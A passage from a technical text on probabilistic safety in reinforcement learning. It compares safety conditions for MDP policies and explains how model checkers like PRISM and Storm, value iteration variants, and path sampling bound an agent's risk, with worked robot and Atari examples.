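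When no policy is fixed, model checkers conventionally require the formula's bound to hold under every policy, whereas condition (d) requires it to hold under at least one. At s0, with n = 3 and Δ = 0.03, the "every policy" version fails because of "short", while (d) holds because of "long".

Definitions also differ on whether the risk may equal the limit. The PCTL formula allows equality, so "long", whose risk is exactly 0.01, satisfies Δ-bounded safety for Δ = 0.01. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli define their sets of safe states with a strict inequality, so at a threshold of 0.01 "long" would not keep s0 in the set.

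Allowing some risk can make it easier both to train an agent and to check the safety condition. In their 2023 work on model-based shielding, Goodall and Belardinelli argue that strict enforcement can make an agent too cautious during training to progress towards the best policy. In *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) point out that checking Δ = 0 may require listing every path of length n, whereas random samples can support a claim about a limit above zero.

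### Which conditions imply which

In a finite MDP, (b) at s is equivalent to (c) at s with Δ = 0. Only finitely many paths with n transitions begin in s and have positive probability under π, and their probabilities add up to 1. Therefore, v_π(s) = 1 if and only if all of these paths are safe.

In a continuous state space, a system can be safe with probability 1 even though an unsafe path exists. Suppose a robot's next position is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only the exact position 0.5 is unsafe. The robot reaches 0.5 with probability 0, but a path to 0.5 exists.

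Condition (c) at s implies (d) at s for the same n and Δ, because π is one of the policies that (d) maximizes over. The converse is false, because if the robot always picks "short", (d) holds at s0 but (c) does not. *RECREG* contains the same relation for the risk over the whole run. For a threshold of 0.03, the safe states are c and g under "short", and s0, c and g under the best available policy.

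Condition (d) lets each state have its own best policy. This freedom is unnecessary for the whole run because, as Heck and colleagues note, there is always a single policy that minimises the risk from all states at once. With a finite horizon, such a policy may need to count steps. Add a state z to the robot example whose only action leads to s0, and keep n = 3. From s0, "long" is best, with 0.99 against 0.95 for "short". From z, the robot has only two transitions left when it reaches s0, so "short" is best, with 1 against 0.99 for "long". No memoryless policy achieves the maximum from both states, but a policy that depends on how many transitions remain does.

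Condition (c) at s also implies that π meets the requirement of (e) at s. Since Δ < 1, v_π(s) is above zero, so at least one path that π can produce from s is safe, and this path begins with π(s). The proof works for Δ = 0.999 as well as 0.03, so (e) is a weak requirement when outcomes are random. If one action leads to an accident with probability 0.999 and another is completely safe, (e) allows both.

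Condition (f) implies (g), because an average of numbers that are all at least 1 − Δ is also at least 1 − Δ. The converse fails for the robot that always picks "short", whose safety probabilities of 0.95 and 1 average 0.975. If Δ = 0 and every start state has positive probability, the two conditions are equivalent, since an average of probabilities can be 1 only if each is 1.

All the conditions except (e) can only become harder to satisfy as n grows. Condition (e) can become easier, because a state that has a safe path over a short horizon may have none over a longer one, and every action is acceptable in a state with no safe path.

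### Does Δ = 0 lead to the policy-level condition?

Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) describe Δ-bounded safety as a property of a state and write that with Δ = 0 "we quickly arrive at the policy level property" of Giacobbe and Kroening. By the definitions above, Δ = 0 gives (b), which differs from (e).

If π satisfies (b) in every state, it also satisfies (e), because every path that π produces from s is safe and begins with π(s). But π can satisfy (b) in every state only if the model has no unsafe states, since a path that begins in an unsafe state already violates Ψ. It is more useful to require (b) only in states from which a safe path with n transitions exists. This still implies (e) in every state, because (e) places no requirement on the remaining states.

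The converse fails even with this restriction. Under "short", the robot satisfies (e) in every state. State s0 has a safe path with three transitions, but (b) fails there because 5% of runs follow s0 b1 b2 u. The difference between "some path" and "all paths" matters whenever an action has more than one possible outcome.

The introduction to Giacobbe and Kroening's paper describes a stricter rule, choosing an action only if all traces that begin with it are safe, whereas equation 2 requires one safe path. In s0, neither action would meet the stricter rule at n = 3. The rule would also be severe in a deterministic game, where the traces after an action differ only in what the agent does later. An action would fail merely because the agent could make a mistake afterwards.

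### What the policy-level condition does protect

In a deterministic system, where each action leads to exactly one next state, (e) can be a strong condition. Suppose every game ends after finitely many moves and (e) covers complete paths, which continue to the terminal state, as in the unbounded version of equation 2. If a safe complete path exists from the start state, a policy that satisfies (e) never enters an unsafe state.

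To prove this, suppose the run has reached a state from which a safe complete path exists. By (e), the policy's action begins such a path. The action has only one possible outcome, so the run moves to the next state on that path, and the rest of the path is a safe complete path from there. The same reasoning applies at every step, so each state the run visits is the first state of a safe path and is therefore safe.

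This works only if the path can end. If a game could continue safely for ever but could end only in an accident, it would have no safe complete path, and (e) would allow any action from the start. The proof also fails when outcomes are random, because the run may not follow the safe path that justified the action. Atari games are deterministic after initialisation, but the emulator framework can add randomness, for instance by repeating the previous action with a probability of 25%.

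The bounded form gives much less protection, even in a deterministic system. Consider a model with four states, of which only u is unsafe:

- From s, the only action leads to s′.
- From s′, "wait" leads to x and "jump" leads to u.
- From x, the only action leads to u, where the system stays.

With n = 2, the relevant paths are these:

| First state | Path with two transitions | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
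| s | s s′ x | yes |
| s | s s′ u | no |
| s′ | s′ x u | no |
| s′ | s′ u u | no |

The move from s to s′ satisfies (e) because it begins the safe path s s′ x. No path with two transitions from s′ is safe, so (e) also accepts "jump" there. The resulting run, s s′ u, is unsafe within two transitions, although a safe path of that length existed from s. The path s s′ x made the first action acceptable, but (e) did not require the policy to follow the rest of it.

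In this model the accident was unavoidable, and "jump" only brought it forward by one step. If s also had an action leading to a permanently safe goal, the move to s′ would still satisfy (e) at n = 2, so (e) would allow an accident that the policy could have avoided altogether. If we replace x with a line of n − 1 safe states that ends in u, the policy can become unsafe at the second transition for any horizon n ≥ 2.

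The gap closes when the horizon n is long enough for the model. Let S_n be the set of states from which a safe path with n transitions exists. In a deterministic system, an action that begins a safe path with n transitions leads to a state in S_{n−1}. If S_{n−1} = S_n, that state is also in S_n, so (e) still requires a safe choice there, and the run stays safe forever. In the model with the extra goal, S_1 contains s′ but S_2 does not, so n = 2 is too short. S_2 and S_3 both consist of s and the goal, so at n = 3 the policy must go to the goal.

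A horizon of 10 frames is long enough for the properties that Giacobbe and Kroening call shallow, provided the game is deterministic. For these properties, a safe strategy always exists at some point in the 10 frames before a violation, so a state with no safe strategy leads to a violation within nine frames.

### A set of start states or a distribution over them

The choice between (f) and (g) depends on how a run begins. In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli use a set of start states and require the limit to hold from each one, as in (f). Giacobbe and Kroening do the same, but allow zero risk, when they test trained agents. They create 30 start states for each game by letting different numbers of moves pass without input, and an agent satisfies a property only if it stays safe from all 30.

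Other authors average over a start distribution. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train robot policies under limits of this kind. One of their examples requires a run to stay in a safe set with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability is taken over the random start, the policy's choices and the environment. This is (g) with n equal to their time horizon T. Their runs include one more state, s_{T+1}, which the safety condition leaves out.

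A model with a single initial state seems to avoid the question of which start states to cover. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use one initial state and remark that this loses no generality. If the original model has a start distribution, we can add a new initial state with one action that leads to each original start state with its probability under that distribution.

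This is correct for a start distribution, but it does not preserve a requirement on each start state. Let s_new be the new state, and label it safe. Its first transition selects a start state, so the horizon must grow from n to n + 1. The probability of staying safe from s_new is then

sum over s in I of μ(s) × v_π(s),

which is exactly the average in (g). Suppose there are two equally likely start states with risks of 0 and 0.1, and the limit is 0.05. Condition (f) fails because of the second start state. From s_new the risk is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so the new model satisfies the limit.

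If the rule depends on the order of events, the modeller must also ensure that the automaton does not treat the label of s_new as part of the run. Otherwise the extra label could count as a step towards a deadline.

We can still use (f) with one initial state if s_new has a separate action for each start state and the limit must hold however an opponent chooses among these actions. The opponent can pick the riskiest start state, so the limit then holds for every start state. If the agent chose instead, it could pick the safest start state, and the requirement would be weaker than (g).

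A limit on average risk only weakly constrains the risk from rare start states. If the average risk is at most Δ, the risk from a particular start state s is at most Δ/μ(s), because s contributes μ(s) times its own risk to the average. For a start state that occurs in 1% of runs, a limit of Δ = 0.05 gives a bound of 5, which excludes nothing. An accident could be certain from that state and would add only 0.01 to the average. To guarantee a risk of at most 0.05 from that state using only an average limit, the designer would have to lower the limit to 0.0005.

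Checking (d) at each start state before imposing (f) shows whether any policy can satisfy (f). If even the best policy exceeds the limit from one start state, no policy can. If (d) holds at every start state, a policy with memory can satisfy (f) by remembering where the run began and following the best policy for that state.

### Expected cost and the probability of a violation

Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning limits an expected cost instead of a probability. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an MDP with a cost function and a limit on the total cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) calls expected cumulative limits the most common type of constraint. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) uses the usual form, in which runs begin from a start distribution and the policy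 must satisfy

E[c_0 + γ c_1 + γ² c_2 + …] ≤ b.

Here c_t is the cost at step t, b is the limit and γ is a discount factor that reduces the weight of later costs. The average is over start states, as in (g), but it is an average of each run's total discounted cost rather than of a yes-or-no result.

Suppose each visit to an unsafe state has a cost of 1, without discounting. Under one policy, a run has 50 violations with probability 0.01 and otherwise none. Under another, a run has one violation with probability 0.5 and otherwise none. Both policies have an expected cost of 0.5, so a limit on expected cost can't distinguish them, even though the second violates the rule in fifty times as many runs.

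The two quantities are nevertheless related. Let N be the number of unsafe states on a path with n transitions. Then

Pr(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N] ≤ (n + 1) × Pr(N ≥ 1).

The left inequality holds because N is at least 1 on every path with a violation, and the right one because N cannot exceed n + 1. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) uses the left inequality to show that a limit on the expected number of violations is a conservative substitute for a limit on the probability of a violation. Under any policy with E[N] ≤ 0.05, at most 5% of runs contain a violation. A limit of 1 or more on E[N] does not restrict this probability.

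The substitute can be much too strict when an unsafe state is absorbing, since the same accident adds to the cost at every later step. With n = 10, if a robot takes the long route and has an accident, nine of the 11 states on its path are u. The long route's expected cost is 0.09, so it would fail a limit of 0.05 despite a risk of only 0.01. Counting only the first unsafe state makes the expected cost equal to the probability of a violation.

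Discounting can have the opposite effect. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at step 300 contributes only about 0.049, so a policy that is certain to cause one violation at that step would satisfy a limit of 0.05.

Mestres and colleagues set the cost so that, without discounting, it limits the expected number of unsafe states, and hence the probability of a violation, to δ. With discounting, they can guarantee only that this probability is at most δκ, where κ is the average of γ^(−k) over k = 0, …, T. For δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, this bound is about 0.086 at T = 100. At T = 500 it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing. Tightening the cost limit by a factor of κ restores the original guarantee but makes behaviour more cautious. They still used discounting in their experiments because it worked better.

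Limiting the expected cost at each step does not prevent violations either. The 2025 survey calls instantaneous constraints the strictest type because they must hold at every time step. This is right if every run must satisfy them, but Wachi and colleagues also describe a version that limits only the expected cost at each step. Suppose every run has 100 states, exactly one of which is unsafe, and the unsafe state is equally likely to be in any position. The expected cost is then 0.01 at each step, yet every run contains a violation.

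Whether one counts states or runs also affects which sets of states look safe. In *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz start from a fixed policy and look for a small set of states that most of its runs never leave. A run escapes the set if any of its states lies outside it. Minimising the expected number of states outside the set is easy, because one can take the states that the policy visits most. Finding the smallest set with a given escape probability is NP-hard even when runs have only two transitions, so no efficient method is known for all cases.

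The set that minimizes the expected number of states outside it may not minimize the probability that a run escapes, meaning that it visits any state outside the set. Suppose all runs start in s0 and have two transitions. With probability 0.6, a run goes to h and then to one of six equally likely states. Otherwise it goes to k and then to m. If the set may contain only three states, {s0, h, k} leaves one state of every run outside, so the expected number outside is 1 but every run escapes. The set {s0, k, m} leaves an expected 1.2 states outside, but only 60% of runs escape. The second set is better for a passenger who needs roadside safety sensors along the whole journey, an example used by Cohen and colleagues.

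### Which condition suits which purpose

For a record of one completed run, (a) is enough. To certify a policy before deployment when no accident is acceptable, the designer needs (b) from every start state. This condition depends only on which transitions are possible, so errors in their probabilities don't affect it unless the model gives a possible transition zero probability, which can invalidate the result.

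If some risk is acceptable and runs always start in the same state, (c) at that state is the natural choice. With several start states, the choice depends on who bears the risk and how well the designer knows the start distribution. A hospital robot that serves several wards should satisfy (f) if each ward is entitled to the same protection. A fleet operator who wants to limit the total number of runs with accidents can use (g), but the guarantee depends on the mix of start states. In the example with risks of 0 and 0.1, if the share of runs from the riskier start grows from 50% to 80%, the average risk rises from 0.05 to 0.08 under the same policy.

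Condition (d) is useful before a policy exists, to check whether a limit is achievable, and during a run, to check whether the agent can still recover. It does not certify the policy the agent follows. The policy-level condition (e) suits deterministic simulators that can run complete paths or a sufficiently long horizon. When outcomes are random, a shield that checks (c) at the current state accounts for probabilities that (e) ignores.

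An expected-cost limit is appropriate when the total accumulated harm matters, as with energy use, machine wear or exposure to a pollutant. If a collision must not happen in more than one run in a hundred, the designer should either limit the probability of a collision to 0.01 or limit the undiscounted expected number of collisions to 0.01. The second option may reject some policies that are safe enough.

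## Calculating the probability of staying safe when the model is known

For the robot with two routes, we could list every path with three transitions. A model with ten possible outcomes per step can have 10^20 paths with 20 transitions, far too many to list. If the transition probabilities are known, a program can instead work backwards from the horizon, storing only one number per state at a time.

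### The backward recursion

Fix a memoryless policy π, and let v_k(s) be the probability that a run from s stays safe for the next k transitions. If s is unsafe, v_k(s) = 0 for every k. If s is safe,

v_0(s) = 1,

v_{k+1}(s) = sum over s′ of P_π(s, s′) × v_k(s′).

After one transition, the run is in some state s′ with k transitions left, and by the Markov assumption, how it got there doesn't matter. The calculation goes from k = 0 to k = n.

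Without a fixed policy, the program compares the available actions in each safe state and keeps the best value:

v_{k+1}(s) = maximum over a in A(s) of the sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) × v_k(s′).

Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the worst value. The three versions answer different questions:

| Version | Question about a run from s |
|---|---|
| Fixed policy | How likely is this agent to stay safe? |
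| Maximum over actions | How likely could the best possible agent be to stay safe? |
| Minimum over actions | What probability of safety can we count on, whatever the agent does? |

If the minimum probability of staying safe over all policies is at least 1 − Δ, every policy meets the limit and there is no need to examine the agent. If the maximum is below 1 − Δ, no policy can meet it. Otherwise, the result depends on the policy.

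In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) calculates all three values, over whole runs, for a benchmark model of intensive care built from about 17,000 patient records. The best policy achieves a survival probability of 0.8751 and the worst 0.633. A neural network that Gross trained also achieves 0.8751. The network first learned to imitate an optimal policy, and a shield replaced every suboptimal action during further training, which makes the match less surprising.

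### The robot example by hand

Each column of this table follows from the one to its left. The rows for s0 give the value of each first action, then the maximum and minimum.

| State | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| b2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s0, "short" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| s0, "long" | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
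| s0, maximum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
| s0, minimum | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

For "short" at k = 2, the calculation is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 1 = 1, because a robot on b1 with one transition left is still safe. At k = 3 it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95, because a robot on b1 with two transitions left is certain to reach u.

The safest first action is therefore "short" when two steps remain and "long" when three or more remain. If the program records the best action in each cell, it produces a policy that depends on the state and the number of remaining steps. The robot needed this kind of policy when it started in the extra state z.

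In practice too, some bounded properties, such as reaching a target within a cost budget, require policies that use the history (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*). Another solution is to include the step count in the state, which makes a memoryless policy sufficient but can multiply the number of states by up to n + 1.

### What the calculation costs

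Each round uses every transition once. If m transitions have positive probability, n rounds take about n × m multiplications. The robot example has nine transitions, so three rounds take 27 multiplications. The program needs to store only the current and previous columns. If it also records the policy, it must store one action per state for each round.

If the rule needs a product with an automaton, this can multiply the calculation time by up to the number of automaton states, which is 32 for the Seaquest deadline. Checking both Seaquest rules at once would require up to 5 × 32 = 160 pairs of automaton states, or 125 if we merged all the pairs in which at least one rule is broken.

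The model's size is usually the bigger problem, because it can grow exponentially with the number of components. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) models the maintenance of three bridges over 20 years. Each bridge has ten possible conditions, which gives 1,000 combinations before the model includes the budget and the year. The full MDP has 156,579 states and 50,915,203 transitions. A fourth bridge would increase the combinations of conditions to 10,000 and the joint maintenance decisions from 64 to 256, not counting budget limits.

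### Risk over the whole run

For a limit on the whole run, there is no horizon to work back from. Let β(s) be the lowest probability, over all policies, that a run from s ever becomes unsafe. Then β(s) = 1 if s is unsafe, and otherwise

β(s) = minimum over a in A(s) of the sum over s′ of P(s, a, s′) × β(s′).

A set of values that satisfies these equations is called a fixed point, because applying the right-hand side leaves it unchanged, and there can be several. At the robot's goal the equation is only β(g) = β(g), so even β(g) = 1 satisfies it and would make an accident look certain from every state. The correct risks are the smallest fixed point, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues state, where β(g) = 0. Dropping the minimum from the equations gives the risk of a fixed policy, and replacing it with a maximum gives the highest risk under any policy.

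Linear programming can solve such equations. For the highest risk, Volk and colleagues give a program that minimises the sum of all the state values while keeping each state's value at least as high as the risk of every action from that state. In the robot example, the value of s0 must be at least 0.05 because of "short" and at least 0.01 because of "long", so the solution is 0.05.

Linear programming takes polynomial time. According to *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), value iteration can need exponentially many rounds in the worst case but often beats general-purpose linear programming solvers on common benchmarks. Value iteration assigns 1 to unsafe states and 0 to all others, then repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the equations. After i rounds, the value of s is the lowest risk within i transitions, which is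 1 minus the maximum safety probability at k = i, so value iteration is the same backward recursion without a fixed number of steps.

### Why stopping early understates the risk

The risk within i transitions can't exceed the risk over the whole run, so value iteration always gives a lower bound on risk. Programs commonly stop when a round changes the values by less than a threshold, which is 10^−6 by default in most probabilistic model checkers. *Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) points out that this threshold in general has no formal relation to the remaining error.

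A slow loop makes the error large. Suppose a robot in state w has an accident with probability a = 0.0000001, reaches the goal with the same probability and otherwise stays in w:

Risk after one round: a = 0.0000001.

True risk: a/(a + a) = 0.5.

The first round changes the value by less than 10^−6, so the program stops and returns a risk of one in ten million, although the true risk is one in two. If the program measures the change relative to the current value instead, it runs for about 910,000 rounds and stops at 0.083, which is closer but still far too low.

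Hartmanns and Kaminski add that value iteration has been accurate enough in most case studies, although the problem has also occurred in benchmarks and real applications. For a safety claim, the direction of the error matters as much as its size, because proving that a system stays within its risk limit requires an upper bound on the risk, while a lower bound can only prove that the system exceeds the limit.

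### Three ways to obtain an upper bound

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice, once from below and once from above. To find the lowest risk, the run from above starts with 0 in states from which some policy is certain to avoid danger, and with 1 everywhere else. A graph search can find the states that start with 0. For a Markov chain, the value from above after n rounds is the earlier upper bound p_n + r_n, the risk within n steps plus the probability that the outcome is still undecided. The program stops when the values from the two runs are close enough. The result is reliable, but computing it can take a long time. In the slow loop, it takes about 69 million rounds for the bounds to come within 10^−6 of each other.

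Interval iteration needs an extra step to calculate the highest risk over all policies. Suppose a robot at a door can wait, or go through and have an accident with probability 0.5. The equation for the highest risk is x = max(x, 0.5), so the iteration from above stays at 1, although the true value is 0.5. Interval iteration therefore has to find the groups of states in which an agent can remain indefinitely and merge each group into a single state.

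Sound value iteration, which Quatmann and Katoen (2018) introduced in *Sound Value Iteration*, uses the undecided probability more cleverly. Suppose a Markov chain has only one undecided state, with whole-run risk x. After k steps, the run has become unsafe with probability p_k or is back in that state with probability r_k, so

x = p_k + r_k × x, and hence x = p_k/(1 − r_k).

For the slow loop, one round gives the exact answer, a/(2a) = 0.5. In the earlier example, where each step has an accident probability of 0.01 and a goal probability of 0.09, one round of the same formula gives 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, so the system meets the limit of 0.1. The bounds p_n and p_n + r_n could not establish this at any horizon.

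With several undecided states, the largest of these ratios is an upper bound on the risk from any of them, and the smallest is a lower bound. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2025) gives a Markov chain for which sound value iteration reaches a precision of 10^−6 in one round, while iteration from both sides takes 682 rounds. MDPs are harder because the policy that is best over the whole run may not be best over k steps, as the robot's two routes illustrate.

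Optimistic value iteration guesses an upper bound and then checks it. Hartmanns and Kaminski run ordinary value iteration until it stops, add a small amount to every value to get the guess, and apply one more round to it. If no value rises, the guess is a correct upper bound. Raising the inputs of a round never lowers its outputs, so value iteration, which starts below the guess, never rises above it. Its limit, the true risk, therefore can't exceed the guess either.

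In the worked example, the maximum probability of reaching a target is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.05, value iteration stops at 0.42, and adding 0.05 gives 0.47 as a guess for an upper bound. The next round turns a value x into 0.1 + 0.8x, so 0.47 rises to 0.476 and the guess fails. The program continues from below with a smaller threshold, reaches 0.4738 and guesses 0.5238. The next round lowers this to 0.5190 and raises no other state's value, so 0.5238 is a valid upper bound. In the slow loop, the check rejects every guess below 0.5, so it would reject the false result of one in ten million.

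Hamel-De le Court and colleagues need such an upper bound to build a shield. They consider these three methods the fastest available in general, with none clearly better than the others.

Rounding can still invalidate the proof, because computers store most fractions inexactly. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, therefore export the values as a certificate that a separate program can check. For an upper bound on the lowest risk, the certificate assigns each state a number that does not rise in the next round. In the robot example, the numbers could be 0 for g, 0.01 for s0 and c, and 1 for b1, b2 and u. At s0, the program checks that min(0.05, 0.01) ≤ 0.01.

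Chatterjee and colleagues found that standard interval iteration produced many invalid certificates. Careful rounding reduced the number, and policy iteration with exact fractions produced none. Together, exact policy iteration and an improved interval iteration certified 396 of 447 benchmark instances. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually exceeded the 15-minute limit. The team also proved its checker correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, but did not verify the step that builds the MDP from the user's description.

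### Counterexamples are sets of paths

A counterexample shows a designer how a policy breaks a safety limit. If every path must be safe, one unsafe path is a complete counterexample. For a probability limit, *Verifying Reachability Properties in Markov Chains via Incremental Induction* (Polgreen, Brain and colleagues, 2019) describes a counterexample as a set of paths to unsafe states whose probabilities add up to more than the limit.

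Suppose the robot has an accident probability of 0.01 and a goal probability of 0.09 per step, and the limit on its total accident probability is 0.05. An accident on the first step has probability 0.01, on the second 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009, on the third 0.0081, and so on. These probabilities can be added because each path stops at its first unsafe state, so no run is counted twice. The six most likely accident paths add up to 0.0469, which is still below the limit, but the seventh raises the total to 0.0522, which shows that the robot exceeds it.

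Sometimes no finite set of paths is enough to prove a violation. The whole-run risk in this example is exactly 0.1, so the robot violates a specification that requires a risk strictly below 0.1, but the probabilities of any finite number of paths add up to less than 0.1. Other sets are finite but too large to be useful to a human reader. Proving that the slow loop exceeds a limit of 0.4 would take about eight million paths that differ only in how long the robot stays in w. It is easier to show the part of the model that produces these paths, which here is the state w with its loop and its transition to u.

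Polgreen and colleagues' algorithm gradually collects states that may lead to a violation and uses them to build inequalities for the risk, without listing the paths. It stops as soon as the inequalities show whether the system meets the limit. The researchers report that it verified rare events in models on which PRISM failed, and that its speed depends on the number of dangerous states.

In an MDP, one policy and a set of its paths can refute the claim that every policy meets a risk limit. Refuting the claim that some policy meets the limit requires ruling out every policy. For example, with a limit of 0.005, the path s0 b1 b2 u rules out "short", the path s0 c u rules out "long", and any mixture of the two also fails because its risk is between 0.01 and 0.05. In larger models, a lower bound on the minimum risk rules out all policies at once if it exceeds the limit.

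### Asking PRISM or Storm

PRISM and another model checker, Storm, can carry out these calculations. The user describes the model as a list of commands. If the numbers 0, 1 and 2 stand for s0, g and b1, the short route is

`[short] s=0 -> 0.95:(s'=1) + 0.05:(s'=2);`

The user also attaches the label "unsafe" to u. The lowest risk within three transitions is then the answer to the query

`Pmin=? [ F<=3 "unsafe" ]`

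For the robot, the answer is 0.01. Changing "min" to "max" gives 0.05, and deleting "<=3" extends the query to the whole run. To find the risk of a particular policy, the user applies the policy to the MDP and then queries the resulting Markov chain.

The model checker first generates the reachable states and a table of transitions. For a bounded query, it then needs only the n rounds of the backward recursion. For a query about the whole run, it simplifies the problem with graph searches and then solves the remaining equations numerically.

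Volk and colleagues demonstrate Storm on a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. The model has 22,469 states and 44,954 transitions. They calculated the highest probability of winning in three ways:

| Method | Result | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 0.6313572987 | 0.015 |
| Policy iteration | 0.6313573066 | 0.24 |
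| Optimistic value iteration | 0.6313576699 | 0.018 |

Value iteration gives a slightly lower result than policy iteration, and optimistic value iteration gives a slightly higher one. When Volk and colleagues loosened the precision from 10^−6 to 0.1, the result fell to 0.5815. If the target had been an accident instead of a win, the looser setting would have understated the risk by five percentage points.

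Errors in the model can matter far more than errors in the arithmetic. In the same game, Volk and colleagues let the probability of each dice outcome vary between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The highest achievable probability of winning can then be anywhere from 0.4315 to 0.7961. Changing the algorithm cannot remove this uncertainty, because it comes from the transition probabilities.

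### Checking a neural network through its Markov chain

A model checker needs only a neural network's choices, even when the network is too complicated to analyse directly. COOL-MC, a tool that connects trained policies to Storm, starts in the initial state and queries the network for an action. It adds the possible next states to a Markov chain and repeats this for each new state. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026) explains that Storm then computes the probability on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, instead of estimating it from sampled runs.

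The saving can be large because the chain leaves out every action that the network would not choose. For the three bridges, Gross trained a network with four hidden layers of 512 neurons. The chain for the query about bridge failure has 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions, less than 0.5% of the transitions in the full MDP. Building and checking it took 51.1 seconds on a machine with 16 GB of memory.

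The probability that at least one bridge fails within 20 years is 3.55% under the network's policy. In the model, a different policy could reduce this probability to zero. The deterioration rates are partly invented, so the figures do not apply to real bridges. The method requires discrete states and actions and a memoryless policy.

In this model the year is part of the state, so a memoryless policy can still behave differently as the horizon approaches. Gross tested for this by changing the year given to the network so that it always acted as if the final four-year budget cycle had begun. The failure probability rose to 7.54%, as one would expect if the network had learned to neglect maintenance near the end, when the resulting collapses would come too late to count.

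## Testing a trained policy by listing or sampling its paths

Model checking requires the transition probabilities. For many games and robots, nobody knows them, but a tester can still run the trained policy and record whether each path stays safe. If the policy can produce only a few paths, the tester can run them all. Otherwise, the tester can use a random sample to estimate v_π(s), the probability that a run from s stays safe up to the horizon.

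### Running every path: the Atari agents

In 2021, Giacobbe and Kroening tested seven trained agents against their 43 safety properties. They ranked 29 learning algorithms by their results on Atari games and kept the best ones for which trained agents were available: A3C, Ape-X, IQN and Rainbow. They added the older DQN for comparison. Some of the seven agents use the same algorithm and differ only in their implementation.

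Each game had 30 start states, reached after 0 to 29 moves without input. From each one, the agent played until the episode ended, and a program labelled every state.

| Result | Value |
|---|---|
| Analyses (43 properties × 7 agents) | 301 |
| Analyses in which all 30 runs were safe | 72 |
| Properties that every agent broke | 24 |
| Properties that every agent satisfied | 4 |
| Correlation between safety and reward | 0.69 |

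The four properties that every agent satisfied account for 28 of the 72 successes. The other 44 come from 105 analyses of the 15 properties on which the agents differed. IQN had the most safe runs, followed by A3C and Ape-X, but no algorithm reached a safety score of 50%.

Three of the four universally satisfied properties are minimal, meaning an agent can hardly score without satisfying them. Giacobbe and Kroening conclude that training for reward produces safe behaviour where progress in the game depends on it, but often not elsewhere. The correlation of 0.69 between reward and safety fits this view, since reward leaves about half of the variation in safety unexplained. Assault fits less well, because every agent overheated its gun, although overheating loses a life and is easy to avoid.

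In most analyses, either all 30 runs were safe or none were. Giacobbe and Kroening take this as a sign that small random changes hardly affect the results. However, the runs' start states are at most 29 idle moves apart, so the runs may just have been similar.

One run per start state is enough because neither the game nor the agent makes random choices after the start, so the policy has exactly one path from each start state. If the labels are correct, the result is exact for these 30 states and needs no confidence level.

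The tests don't cover any other start. The usual Atari test framework waits for a random number of moves between 0 and 30, and if that range includes 30, the tests miss the start after 30 idle moves. They also leave out starts that replay a human's opening moves, and random changes to the agent's actions during play. One common setting repeats each action three, four or five times with equal probability. After 20 decisions, a single start state can lead to 3^20 paths, or about 3.5 billion, so the tester has to sample.

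### How many paths a sample needs

Suppose a tester draws m independent paths with n transitions from state s. Let X_i be 1 if path i is safe and 0 if it is not. Each X_i has mean v = v_π(s), so the share of safe paths,

v̂ = (X_1 + … + X_m)/m,

is an estimate of v. In *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, Goodall and Belardinelli use Hoeffding's inequality to bound its error. For independent values between 0 and 1, the inequality gives

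Pr(|v̂ − v| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²).

The tester wants this probability to be at most δ, so it is enough that

2 exp(−2mε²) ≤ δ.

Dividing by 2, taking logarithms and solving for m gives

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, ln(200) is about 5.298, and dividing by 0.005 gives 1,059.7, so the tester needs 1,060 paths.

| Error ε | Failure probability δ | Paths needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 1,060 |
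| 0.05 | 0.0001 | 1,981 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 26,492 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 2,649,159 |

Increasing precision takes many more sampled paths than increasing confidence. Making ε ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many paths, whereas making δ a hundred times smaller less than doubles the number.

Neither the number of states nor the horizon appears in the formula. A longer horizon makes each path take longer to run but doesn't increase the number of paths needed. The policy may use its whole history, and the tester does not need to know the full state, as long as each path gets a correct label. These are large advantages over the backward recursion, which needs a complete table of states and transitions.

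The paths have to be independent. If a tester runs a deterministic game 1,060 times from the same start, all the runs are identical, so the sample contains only one distinct path. Runs that share a random seed cause the same problem.

The probability δ refers to the sampling, not to the policy. If many testers each drew 1,060 paths, at most about 1% of them would get an estimate wrong by 0.05 or more. A single tester cannot tell from the estimate alone whether its error is that large.

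### Testing with runs that never fail

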